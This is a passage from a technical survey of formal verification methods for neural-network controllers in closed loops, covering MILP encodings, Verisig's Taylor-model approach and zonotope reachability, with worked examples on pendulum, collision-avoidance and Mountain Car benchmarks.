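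Solving the exact problem can take a lot of computation, because the solver may have to search through the settings of the binary variables. Five steps of the example loop have ten binary variables and therefore 1,024 settings. For a nonzero start, only two of these settings have a solution, one for positive starts and one for negative starts, but the solver has to find them by branch and bound. It first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, the solver tries fixing one variable at 0 and then at 1.

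The amount of splitting needed depends heavily on the constants. With r = 1 in the first step, the relaxed program already gives the exact largest value of x(1), 0.5. With a needlessly large r = 1,000, the constraints still describe the same controller when δ and γ are whole numbers, but the relaxed program allows x(1) to reach 250.25. The solver must then split on binary variables to find the exact value.

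### The pendulum

Akintunde and colleagues tested NSVerify on a standard machine learning exercise in which a controller applies a torque to bring a pendulum upright and keep it there. The state is the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity, and the torque a is limited to between −2 and 2. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second. In each step, the velocity changes by (15·sin θ + 3a)/20, and the angle then changes by a twentieth of the new velocity.

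The sine is not piecewise linear, so the researchers trained small ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine and built the environment from them. Encoding one step of the loop took 1,214 constraints on 975 variables, 246 of them binary, and Gurobi solved it in about 50 milliseconds. In the first experiment, the pendulum started out leaning left and falling left, with a velocity between −0.18 and −0.10. The tool found an initial state from which the velocity went below −0.20 after one step, because the controller applied a torque of −0.018, which pushes the pendulum further left. For the mirror-image case on the right, the tool proved that no such state exists. The controller had therefore learned to behave differently on each side, although the physics is symmetrical.

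The experiments over several steps began with the pendulum upright or up to π/64 to the right, moving right at up to 0.3. The researchers varied the number of steps from 1 to 8 and checked whether the angle could still exceed a small threshold at the end. After enough steps the tool proved that it could not, and smaller thresholds took more steps. The size of the program grew in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time grew much faster:

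| Steps | Binary variables (approximate) | Solving time, by threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 984 | 1.5 to 2.2 s |
| 6 | 1,476 | 17 to 20 s |
| 8 | 1,968 | 77 to 150 s |

Eight steps are 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion.

These proofs apply to an approximation of the pendulum, not to its original equations. The paper measures the approximation's error with a metric such as the average difference over a sample of points, which does not bound the error at any particular point. The printed traces suggest that the error was noticeable. In the left-hand experiment, the tool reported a final velocity of −0.200, whereas the original equations give about −0.204 from the same start and torque. Both steps of another published trace are off by a similar amount in the same direction, which is more than rounding explains. The left-hand counterexample still holds when recomputed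 with the original equations, since −0.204 is also beyond −0.20. (Its printed starting angle, −0.049, is outside the experiment's stated range, so one of the two is probably a misprint.) But there is no equivalent check for a proof. Akintunde and colleagues point out that longer horizons need a finer approximation, because the effect of the error grows with the number of steps.

### Controllers with memory

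A controller that sees only part of the state may need to remember earlier observations. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to recurrent networks, which keep a vector of hidden values and update it at each step from its previous value and the new observation. Over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network computes the same function as a larger feedforward network in which each layer carries out one update. Akintunde and colleagues proved this equivalence and applied the MILP encoding to the feedforward network. Their tool, RNSVerify, is therefore exact for any bounded run of a piecewise-linear environment.

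RNSVerify also checks two kinds of property over time. The first is that a condition holds after k steps. The second is that a condition p holds until another condition q becomes true, which must happen within k steps. This can express "the car stays in its lane until it stops". To check the second kind, RNSVerify extends the run one step at a time, keeps only the runs where q has not yet become true, and looks for one that violates p.

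The problem's size and running time depended heavily on how the observations entered the unrolled network. One exact encoding transforms all the observations in the first layer and carries the results forward until they are needed. Another, also exact, carries the raw observations forward and transforms each one only when it is needed. For eight steps of the pendulum with a 16-unit recurrent controller, the first encoding produced 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds, while the second produced 4,970 variables and took 0.7 seconds.

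In both versions, the program grows faster than the horizon because the procedure adds an unrolling of length n for each step n. A program for eight steps therefore contains unrollings of every length from one to eight. Treating the hidden values as extra state variables would require only one update per step.

### Environments with several possible next states

All these systems are deterministic, so each initial state leads to a single future. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) lets the transition function return a finite set of next states. The environment may move to any of them, so the possible futures form a tree. Such a model can represent a human who might follow an instruction in any of several ways, or a part of the world that the controller cannot observe.

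A property must now refer to paths through the tree. The researchers use a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), a standard language for describing branching futures. AX^k φ means that φ holds after k steps on every path, and EX^k φ means that φ holds after k steps on at least one path. Bounded safety, AG^k safe, requires every state in the first k steps of every path to be safe. The operators can be nested, so AX^1 EX^1 φ means that whatever the environment does first, it can then move to a state where φ holds.

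The difficulty of verification depends on which of these properties the engineer needs:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaching a condition at some unspecified time | Undecidable, even with one next state per action |
| Any formula of bounded CTL | In coNExpTime and PSpace-hard |
| Bounded safety | coNP-complete |
| Reaching a set after n steps, with one next state per action | NP-complete |

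The last line comes from the 2018 paper. The 2020 proof of the first line resembles the one by Schilling and Zimmermann, but it encodes a Turing machine, storing the tape on each side of the reading head as a real number. The machine can be placed in the environment instead of the controller. The second line gives a lower and an upper bound. PSpace-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and coNExpTime is a larger class in which even checking a counterexample may take exponential time. Bounded safety is easier because a violation consists of one starting state and one path, which a computer can check quickly when given both. Most of the benchmarks need this kind of property.

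There are two ways to turn a branching system into MILPs. The monolithic encoding puts everything into one program, with extra binary variables that select the environment's choice at each step. The compositional encoding writes a separate program for each sequence of choices. With three choices per step, it needs 729 programs for six steps and 59,049 for ten. But each program is smaller than the monolithic one, and a computer can solve several at once and stop as soon as one yields a counterexample.

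### VerticalCAS and the pilot's choice

The main test was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The advisories range from "clear of conflict" through "do not climb" and "do not descend" to orders to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. (The paper gives these rates in feet per second, apparently by mistake, since they would then be supersonic.) Each network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and nine outputs, which score the advisories. The highest-scoring advisory becomes the new one. Selecting a network and picking the highest score are both piecewise linear, so the whole controller can be encoded in a MILP.

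Let h be the intruder's relative altitude, v the ownship's climb rate and τ the time until horizontal separation is lost. The pilot responds to the new advisory with an acceleration c, and one second later the state is

h′ = h − v − 0.5c, v′ = v + c, τ′ = τ − 1,

together with the new advisory. If the climb rate already complies with the advice, c is zero. Otherwise the pilot may choose from a range, such as g/4 to g/3 for "do not descend", where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. The transition function must have finitely many results, so the researchers replaced the range with three values: g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. A proof therefore covers a pilot who picks one of the three every second, but not one who uses the values in between.

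The researchers required the vertical separation to exceed 100 feet after k seconds, whatever the pilot chose and however far apart the aircraft were horizontally, which is stricter than requiring no near mid-air collision. In every initial state, the intruder was 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, 25 seconds remained, and the ownship was descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second.

At 19.5 the aircraft stayed more than 100 feet apart for all six seconds, and at 28.5 they were closer than that for four of the six. At 22.5 the tool produced a trace in which the networks advise a climb every second, the pilot responds each time with g/4, and after three seconds the intruder is 97.7 feet below. This violates the property but is not a collision, since 22 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and by then the ownship has begun to climb.

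The 2020 version of the tool worked best with separate programs. The developers later improved the encoding and renamed the tool VenMAS, and a single program then worked better. The times below are for proving that the start at 19.5 is safe at the given second.

| Version | Second | One program | Separate programs, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | No result in two hours | 797 s |
| VenMAS | 6 | 0.18 s | 1.7 s |
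| VenMAS | 10 | 0.48 s | 172 s |

The improvement of more than 40,000 times is probably due mainly to the much tighter bounds that VenMAS computes on every variable before it writes the program, since somewhat newer hardware and a newer version of Gurobi cannot account for a difference that large. If the bounds show that the last advisory was "clear of conflict", for instance, VenMAS leaves out the other eight networks. If they show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, its binary variable has only one possible value. This has the same effect as choosing r = 1 instead of r = 1,000 in the example loop.

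When the ownship descends at about 40 feet per second, some starting states lie close to the border between safe and unsafe at the ninth and tenth seconds, and the bounds loosen because the advisory becomes uncertain. VenMAS took 29 minutes to solve one such query as a single program, and at 43.5 feet per second none of its methods finished the query for the tenth second within an hour.

Separate programs did better on a second test, a slippery three-by-three grid known as FrozenLake. An agent that tries to move one way may slide to either side, so it can be in any of three cells after one step. The single program has to bound all three possibilities at once, and the resulting box includes combinations that correspond to no cell. Each separate program covers only one of the three outcomes, so it represents the cell exactly. VenMAS proved that the trained agent always avoids the holes for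 ten steps, but also that it is not guaranteed to reach the goal in a given number of steps.

### A pilot who follows one rule

Entrants in the 2026 ARCH competition simplified VerticalCAS further by assuming that the pilot either always chooses the "middle" acceleration or always chooses the "worst". Each starting state then has one possible path instead of many, so tools for deterministic systems can analyse it.

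The update formula is simple enough that we can work out the effect of the choice of rule by hand. Suppose the networks advise a climb every second, as they do in the published trace, and the intruder starts 129 feet below. The smallest acceleration, g/4, is then the worst response because the ownship keeps descending for longest.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Seconds at which separation is under 100 ft, always g/4 | The same, always 7g/24 |
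|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | None | None |
| 22.5 | 3 | None |
| 25.5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 28.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

The column for g/4 agrees with the results of Akintunde and colleagues, including the four unsafe seconds at 28.5. The two rules give different results at 22.5. A pilot who always takes the middle value comes no closer than about 103 feet, so a tool can correctly report the start as safe if it assumes this pilot. A pilot who pulls more gently, as the benchmark permits, comes within 98 feet.

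The full property says that every permitted pilot stays safe. A counterexample under either rule refutes it by showing one permitted pilot who does not. A proof under a fixed rule covers only one sequence of accelerations from each starting state. Even with only three values to choose from, there are 59,049 possible sequences over ten seconds.

The worst rule gives stronger evidence than the middle one. If the advice stays the same, a gentler pull leaves the ownship lower at every later second, so a proof for g/4 covers every other choice. But the advice depends on the state, and a pilot who pulls harder at first reaches altitudes and climb rates that the g/4 pilot never does, where the networks may give different advice. A proof for the worst rule would cover all pilots only if someone also proved that the advice does not differ there.

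### Bounding smooth dynamics with straight lines

VerticalCAS fits a MILP without approximation because its update is linear once the pilot has chosen. Most machines have smooth, nonlinear dynamics, and NSVerify's trained approximation of them has no guaranteed accuracy. OVERT, a method from Stanford University, bounds each nonlinear function above and below with piecewise-linear functions, and the MILP lets the function's value lie anywhere between them. Every true trajectory of the step formula is then a solution of the MILP, so if no solution reaches the unsafe set, the loop is safe.

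The drag term in the cruise-control benchmark, 0.0001·v², is an example. For speeds between 20 and 40 m/s, the curve v² lies below the line 60v − 800, which joins its endpoints, and above the line 60v − 900, which touches it at v = 30. The lines are 100 apart, so the bounds on the drag term are 0.01 apart, compared with a drag term of 0.09 at 30 m/s. These bounds need no binary variables.

If the margin is too wide, the engineer can divide the range into two pieces of 10 m/s each, which reduces the gap to a quarter, 0.0025. The lower bound still needs no binary variable, because the value must lie above both touching lines at every speed. The upper bound does need one, because each joining line is valid only on its own piece and the program has to select the right one. Modelling the dynamics more accurately therefore adds binary variables to those already needed for the network.

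OVERT applies this to functions of one variable, so it first breaks more complicated expressions down into them. For example, the product xy can be written as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which leaves two squares to bound. But OVERT bounds each part separately, so the margins add up. In the unicycle benchmark, the term x4·cos(x3) has one margin for the cosine and more for the product.

Its successor, OvertPoly, can bound a function of several variables directly, using "polyhedral enclosures". *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the construction, which starts from a finite set of points in the function's domain, with a lower and an upper value at each. For v², the points could be the speeds 20, 30 and 40, with upper values of 400, 900 and 1,600 and lower values 25 below those. The four values at 20 and 30 are the corners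 of a thin quadrilateral that contains the curve between those speeds, and a second quadrilateral covers 30 to 40.

With two variables, the points lie in a plane, which the method divides into triangles. The lower and upper values at a triangle's three corners define a solid that contains the graph of the function above that triangle. In higher dimensions, simplices replace the triangles. The enclosure is the union of these solids, and a MILP can represent it exactly, using binary variables to select the simplex.

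The division follows Delaunay's rule, under which no point may lie inside the circle through a triangle's corners. The rule can allow more than one division. For example, a rectangle's four corners lie on one circle, so either diagonal may split it, and the definition requires the enclosure to hold for both. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten values for each variable give 100 points for two variables and 10,000 for four, so it matters how many variables each part of the dynamics involves.

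An enclosure over-approximates the true function, so a MILP solution that reaches the unsafe set may use values the function never takes. The engineer can check by simulating the loop from the solution's initial state. Akinwande and colleagues also define the next state by an Euler step, whose error needs a separate bound.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

All the methods so far follow the system forwards from its initial states. FABRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification), published in March 2026, also works backwards from the unsafe set or the goal. The states that can reach the unsafe set within the horizon form a backward reachable set. If it contains no initial state, the system is safe.

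In the example loop, the state halves at each step. A state beyond ±2 must therefore have come from beyond ±4, before that from beyond ±8, and so on. None of these sets overlaps the permitted starts, [−1, 1], so no permitted start ever leads beyond ±2. For a goal of [−0.1, 0.1], the states that reach it in three steps are those in [−0.8, 0.8], and in four steps those in [−1.6, 1.6]. The second interval contains every permitted start, so the system is always in the goal after four steps.

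With disturbances, there are two kinds of backward set, one containing the states that must reach the target and the other containing the states that may. Suppose an unknown disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 acts on the example loop at each step, and the target is [−0.5, 0.5]. Any state in [−0.8, 0.8] reaches the target in one step whatever the disturbance, while any state in [−1.2, 1.2] reaches it for at least one possible disturbance. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires the first set, and proving that it avoids an unsafe region requires the second.

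The two proofs also need approximations that err in opposite directions. The computed set of states that may reach danger must err on the large side, since a missing state could be a dangerous start. The computed set of states that must reach the goal has to err on the small side, because the proof guarantees that every state in it gets there. Forward analysis needs only sets that err on the large side, which is one reason backward analysis has received less attention. Another is that a network is hard to run in reverse. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so from an output of zero we can tell only that the input was not positive.

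Akinwande and colleagues present one algorithm that computes sets larger than the true ones and three that compute smaller sets. Of these three, one favours speed, another favours precision, and the third balances the two. All use polyhedral enclosures for nonlinear dynamics. They report that the algorithms significantly outperform earlier ones on a representative set of benchmarks, and that combining them with forward analysis improves on forward analysis alone.

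Combining forward and backward calculations limits the number of steps over which each accumulates error. To cover twenty steps, a tool could compute the states reachable from the initial set in the first ten and the states that may reach danger in the last ten. If the two sets do not overlap at step ten, no trajectory from the initial set can reach danger at step twenty.

The backward form of the goal property is slightly stricter than the forward one, because it requires the system to be in the goal after the same number of steps from every initial state. A system that passes through the goal and leaves again can satisfy the forward form but fail the backward one if it reaches the goal at different times from different initial states.

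### Network size and horizon

The running time of all these methods depends on the number of binary variables, and in the worst case each additional variable doubles the search. The number of variables is roughly the number of undecided ReLUs in the controller multiplied by the number of steps, plus any used to encode the dynamics. The pendulum loop has 246 binary variables per step, so it would need about 12,300 to cover fifty steps, the length of the cruise-control benchmark.

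An unusually weak encoding does not seem to explain NSVerify's results. Akintunde and colleagues also ran it on 81 queries about networks alone, with a limit of two hours each. It solved 63 per cent, while the best of the four other tools they tested solved 69 per cent.

Tighter bounds can postpone the growth, as the improvement from the 2020 tool to VenMAS shows, but they help least for initial states near the border between safe and unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish combinatorial methods, such as these, from propagation methods, which pass a simplified set through the network and the dynamics in turn. Propagation usually handles many state variables better but gives looser results. CLIPPER instead moves the dynamics into a solver built for networks.

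## How Verisig rewrites the network as part of the plant

Verisig takes the opposite approach to CLIPPER by turning the controller into differential equations and passing them, together with the plant's equations, to a solver built for dynamics. When Ivanov and colleagues developed it at the University of Pennsylvania in 2018, the piecewise-linear methods of network verifiers could not represent most plants. Control engineers already had tools that could handle nonlinear differential equations, but not neural networks.

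### A neuron as a differential equation

The method relies on a property of the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope depends only on its own value: σ′ = σ·(1 − σ). Let x be the input to a neuron and define g(t) = σ(tx). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g).

At t = 0, g is σ(0) = 1/2, and at t = 1 it is σ(x). A solver that starts at 1/2 and integrates this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore computes the neuron's output. The variable t is unrelated to physical time.

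For x = 1 the equation is dg/dt = g·(1 − g). The value of g starts at 0.5 and initially rises at a rate of 0.25. At t = 0.5 it has reached 0.622 and the rate has fallen to 0.235. At t = 1 it is 0.731, which is σ(1). If x can be anywhere in [0, 1], the solver treats x as an extra variable that never changes and follows all the solutions together. At t = 1 the solutions fill [0.5, 0.731], which is exactly the sigmoid's range for those inputs.

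The new equation uses only multiplication and subtraction, with no exponentials, so it suits solvers for polynomial dynamics. The same approach works for tanh, another S-shaped activation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Its equation is dg/dt = x·(1 − g²), with g starting at 0.

### Layers as modes

A hybrid system changes continuously within a mode and can switch suddenly between modes. A heated room, for example, has one mode with the heater on and another with it off, and the temperature follows a different equation in each. A guard is the condition for leaving a mode, and a reset changes the values of variables at the switch.

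Verisig makes each layer of the network a mode. Every neuron gets two variables, one for its weighted input, which stays constant during the mode, and one for g. All the neurons in a layer run together for one unit of time. When the clock reaches 1, a reset computes the next layer's weighted inputs from the values of g, returns every g to 1/2 and sets the clock back to 0. After the last hidden layer, the reset computes the action. Because every layer reuses the same variables, a network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the action.

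Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, y1 between 2 and 3 and y2 between 1 and 2. Its two hidden neurons receive 0.3·y1 + 0.2·y2 + 0.1 and 0.1·y1 + 0.5·y2 + 0.2, and the action is three times the first neuron's output plus five times the second's. The weighted inputs lie in [0.9, 1.4] and [0.9, 1.5]. After one unit of time, the values of g are at most 0.802 and 0.818, and the action lies between 5.69 and 6.49. The network gives the same range because the translation introduces no error.

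The plant model is also a hybrid system, so a few more switches can join it to the network. The plant runs until the end of a control period, when a switch passes its measurements to the network's first mode. After the network's last mode, another switch passes the new action to the plant, where it stays constant for the next period. The plant's clock stops while the network's modes run, so the model assumes that the network computes its action instantly.

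### How Flow* follows the combined system

Ivanov and colleagues gave the combined system to Flow*, a general-purpose tool for nonlinear hybrid systems. Flow* represents sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. In the lecture slides *Hybrid Systems*, Ábrahám approximates e^x on [−1, 1] by 1 + x with a remainder of [−0.8, 0.8]. Adding the term x²/2 allows a smaller remainder, [−0.3, 0.3].

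*Flow* (2013), by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, describes how the tool divides a period of time into short segments. For each segment, it computes a polynomial in the starting state and the time, then proposes a remainder. It tests the remainder by inserting the resulting Taylor model into the integral form of the differential equation. If the result fits inside the proposed Taylor model, that model contains all the true solutions. If the remainder has to be larger than the user allows, the tool can halve the segment or raise the degree of the polynomial.

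Suppose the controller in the example loop is instead −0.5·tanh(x). On [−1, 1], tanh(x) differs from x by at most 0.24, so x + [−0.24, 0.24] is a simple Taylor model of it. The next state, x − 0.5·tanh(x), becomes 0.5x + [−0.12, 0.12], which has a radius of 0.62. This matches the true radius to two decimal places, whereas adding the state and action intervals gives 1.38. The Taylor model gives a tighter bound because it expresses the state and action as polynomials in the same starting state, which preserves the connection between them.

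### Mountain Car and the quadrotor

The first case study was Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning task. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Its position p and velocity v change at each step by

p′ = p + v, v′ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p).

The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. It earned 100 points for reaching the top and lost 0.1u² at each step. By convention, a controller has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues instead tried to prove that this controller scores at least 90 whenever the car starts at rest from a position in [−0.6, −0.4].

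The researchers had to divide this range because the controller behaves very differently from different starting points and the computed sets became too large. Verisig proved the property for twelve pieces that together cover [−0.59, −0.4]. Each piece took between 8 and 24 minutes, and all twelve took about three hours. Verisig could not prove the property for the last piece, [−0.6, −0.59]. The researchers then found that the controller scores only 88 from −0.6, so the property is false there.

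In the second case study, a network imitated a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by optimising over a period ahead. The network steered a quadrotor with six state variables along a planned path between obstacles. It had two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and chose one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The quadrotor started within 0.05 metres of the plan in each horizontal direction and had to stay within 0.32 metres of it for 30 control steps. Earlier work had bounded the deviation by simulation, but only from a single starting state.

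Verisig proved the property for all sixteen pieces of the starting set, in 11 to 59 minutes each. The discrete choice of action made verification harder than in Mountain Car. When a computed set contains states that lead to different actions, the analysis has to follow each action separately, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The researchers also compared Verisig, on networks alone, with a MILP encoding that approximated each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces. The MILP was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because each extra layer repeats the same kind of computation.

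### Dropping the differential equation

Following a neuron's curve from t = 0 to t = 1 wastes computation when only the endpoint matters, so *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) replaced this step with a Taylor series. The method bounds the neuron's input, expands the sigmoid around the midpoint of that range and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem. The result is a Taylor model, so it combines directly with Flow*'s treatment of the plant.

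Most pieces of the Mountain Car problem now took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes, and each piece of the adaptive cruise control problem took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The differential equation had made the first version possible, but representing the network and plant in the same way was the more lasting idea. NNV, which analyses the two separately, had similar running times on cruise control but ended with sets two to three times larger than Verisig's. Ivanov and colleagues think that converting between representations probably caused the difference.

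The researchers also verified a small racing car that turns a corner using 21 laser distance measurements. The environment model therefore had to include the sensor, with equations for the distance along each beam given the car's position and heading. If a beam could hit either of two walls, the analysis had to follow both cases. They divided a starting range of 20 centimetres into 40 pieces and proved that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

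### What Verisig 2.0 changed

The polynomial in a Taylor model preserves the dependence between state and action, but the remainder does not. In the tanh loop, the remainder of ±0.12 after one step enters both the state and the action at the next. Taylor model arithmetic treats these as two independent errors and adds them. Repeating the simple calculation above gives these results:

| Step | True radius | Polynomial part | Remainder | Computed radius |
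|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

By the fourth step the computed set is growing while the true set keeps shrinking. In *Verisig 2.0* (2021), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues adapted two remedies from work on hybrid systems. One of these, shrink wrapping, absorbs the remainder into the polynomial. After the first step of the tanh loop, it would replace 0.5x + [−0.12, 0.12] with 0.62z, where z is a new variable between −1 and 1. The next step then gives 0.31z + [−0.034, 0.034], whose radius of 0.34 matches the true value. With several state variables the replacement is a box, which may be larger than the original set. The tool therefore applies shrink wrapping only when the remainder exceeds both one per cent of the set's range and one millionth.

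Preconditioning deals with sets that lie at an angle to the axes. To multiply two Taylor models, the tool bounds the ranges of their polynomials with a box. If two inputs rise and fall together, the true set may be a thin diagonal strip, but the box around it also contains many combinations that never occur. Verisig 2.0 rotates the set in each layer to line it up with the axes, computes the activations, and then expresses the result in the original variables. This slows the growth of the remainder. Verisig 2.0 can also process the neurons in a layer in parallel.

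Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 controllers tested on ten benchmarks, and the earlier version verified 11. The table shows six of the controllers, with times in seconds.

| Benchmark (hidden layers × neurons) | Earlier Verisig | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B5, a system with three variables (3 × 100, sigmoid) | 1,063 | 196 | 51 |
| Cruise control (3 × 20) | Not verified | 1,512 | 529 |
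| Mountain Car (2 × 16) | 33 | 52 | 48 |
| Mountain Car (2 × 200) | Not verified | 4,311 | 1,241 |
| Quadrotor (2 × 20) | 703 | 697 | 636 |
| Racing car (2 × 64) | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 |

The paper reports speed-ups of up to 21 times over the earlier Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN*, a tool that approximates networks by sampling them. Both figures use the 40-core times, and the same comparisons on one core give speed-ups of about 5 and 161 times. The racing result is hard to interpret because the 2021 article had already reported times under an hour for pieces of the same width. The extra proofs are stronger evidence of improvement, since using more processors does not make the computed sets tighter.

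The cruise-control result covers 1/320 of the competition benchmark's starting set, because the lead car's position varies by 1 metre instead of 20 and each car's speed by 0.05 m/s instead of 0.2. The goal was also different, with numbers that match a narrow range of final speeds for the two cars rather than the rule about the distance between them.

### Limits of the method

All versions of Verisig described here require smooth activations. A ReLU has a corner at zero and therefore no Taylor series there, so Verisig cannot analyse the example loop's original controller. Ivanov and colleagues suggested approximating such networks with sigmoid networks and proving a bound on the error, but left this for later work.

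Larger networks also produce larger errors. On Mountain Car, the remainder grew significantly faster with larger controllers. Depth should have a similar effect, because each layer multiplies the incoming remainder by its weights and adds an error of its own. So although running time grows linearly with depth, the final set for a deep network may be too large to prove anything. Ivanov and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of network size for later work.

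Flow* imposes other limits. Ivanov and colleagues define safety over all future time, but Flow* covers only a chosen period and a maximum number of switches. It also restricts the environment model. The racing car's equations contain an inverse tangent, which Flow* did not support, so the researchers assumed that the car never slips sideways. They considered this reasonable at low speeds, but the proof applies only to a car that does not slip. Users also have to choose step sizes and polynomial degrees, and in these studies the researchers divided the starting sets by hand.

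### From networks to optimisers

Verisig was one of three tools in the first ARCH competition for neural network control systems, according to the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019). Ivanov's group has since applied the same approach to controllers that are not neural networks. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), Le, McCandless and colleagues study controllers that choose each action by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps. They treat each improvement as a step of a second, digital system inside the physical one, much as Verisig treated each layer as a mode. They then use Taylor models to track the physical state and the planned actions together.

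The two test systems are a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and a cart balancing a pole. Each must settle into a small box around its target within five seconds, with ten control decisions per second. The cart's controller takes eight gradient steps per decision and plans six actions ahead. The written-out formula for the gradient of its first action has 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. To limit the error from such formulas, Le and colleagues apply shrink wrapping to the physical and digital variables separately, which splits one large problem into two smaller ones.

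## How NNV, JuliaReach, CORA, POLAR and CROWN-Reach pass sets around the loop

Verisig combined the network and the plant into one hybrid system and gave it to one solver. Most later tools analyze the network and the differential equations separately and pass sets of states and actions between the two analyses. Developers can then reuse existing software for each analysis, and if both are sound, so is the combination. The difficulty is then in passing the sets, which can discard information about which action belongs to which state.

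### One control period

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm these tools share. Each round covers one control period and begins with a set that contains every state the system can be in at that moment.

1. The network analysis encloses the controller's outputs over this set, which gives a set of actions.
2. The plant analysis integrates the differential equation over the period, with each action constant. The result is a chain of sets, called flowpipes, that cover the states at every moment of the period.
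3. The tool checks the property. For an "avoid" property, no flowpipe may touch the unsafe set.
4. The set at the end of the period becomes the starting set of the next round.

The cruise-control benchmark takes fifty rounds. Because flowpipes cover the time between samples, the proof also accounts for states that enter and leave an unsafe region between two decisions. Fixed calculations on the network's input or output, such as subtracting 20 from the output in the unicycle benchmark, become extra steps before or after the network step.

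Every set in this procedure contains the true one, so the result is sound, but the sets can grow for two reasons. First, the network tool and the plant tool often describe sets in different ways, so converting a set from one form to the other may require a larger approximation. Second, if the network analysis returns only a range of actions, as in the engineer's interval calculation for the example loop, the link between each state and its action is lost. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that this amounts to assuming that the controller could apply both of its extreme actions at every state.

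### The example loop with zonotopes

A zonotope is a simple kind of set that can preserve part of the link. For a single number, it has the form

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …,

where c is the centre and each coefficient e can be anything from −1 to 1. Several quantities can share a coefficient, and they then rise and fall together.

To pass a zonotope through a ReLU, a tool needs a straight line with a margin on each side that contains the ReLU's graph. Suppose the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the line as

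ReLU(z) = u/(u − l)·z + m ± m, with m = −ul/(2(u − l)).

In the example loop, x lies in [−1, 1], so the slope is 0.5 and m is 0.25. The two hidden units give

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁,

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

The controller multiplies the first by −0.5 and the second by 0.5 and adds them, which gives the action −0.5x − 0.125e₁ + 0.125e₂, or −0.5x ± 0.25. Adding the state gives

x(1) = 0.5x ± 0.25.

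The radius is now 0.75. The −0.5x in the action cancels half of the state because both refer to the same x. Repeating the calculation multiplies the radius by 0.75 each time:

| Step | True radius | Zonotopes | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.59 |

The zonotope is too wide because it gives each ReLU its own error coefficient. In the real controller, both errors equal 0.5·|x| − 0.25, so they cancel. The zonotope allows one to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. Its sets still shrink, which proves that [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant. The interval calculation could not prove this.

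The improvement comes entirely from the shared x. The expression −0.5x ± 0.25 allows actions from −0.75 to 0.75, wider than the true range of −0.5 to 0.5. If a tool computed this zonotope but passed only its range to the plant analysis, x(1) would have a radius of 1.75, worse than the 1.5 from exact intervals.

### One polynomial for the whole network

Two earlier tools, Sherlock and ReachNN, preserved the link by replacing the entire network with a polynomial in the state plus an error margin. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, Sherlock fits its polynomial to sampled outputs of the network by regression, while ReachNN*, the later version of ReachNN, uses Bernstein polynomials, which blend a function's values at evenly spaced points.

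A sound margin has to hold between the sampled points as well as at them. ReachNN uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so the output can change only a little between samples that are close enough together. But the number of samples rises steeply with the number of inputs. At 100 samples per input, a network with two inputs needs 10,000 samples and one with six needs a trillion. Wang and colleagues say that such methods cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions, and that methods that go through the network layer by layer have replaced them. A layer-by-layer method never has to sample more than one variable at a time, because each neuron's activation function has just one input.

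### Star sets and triangles

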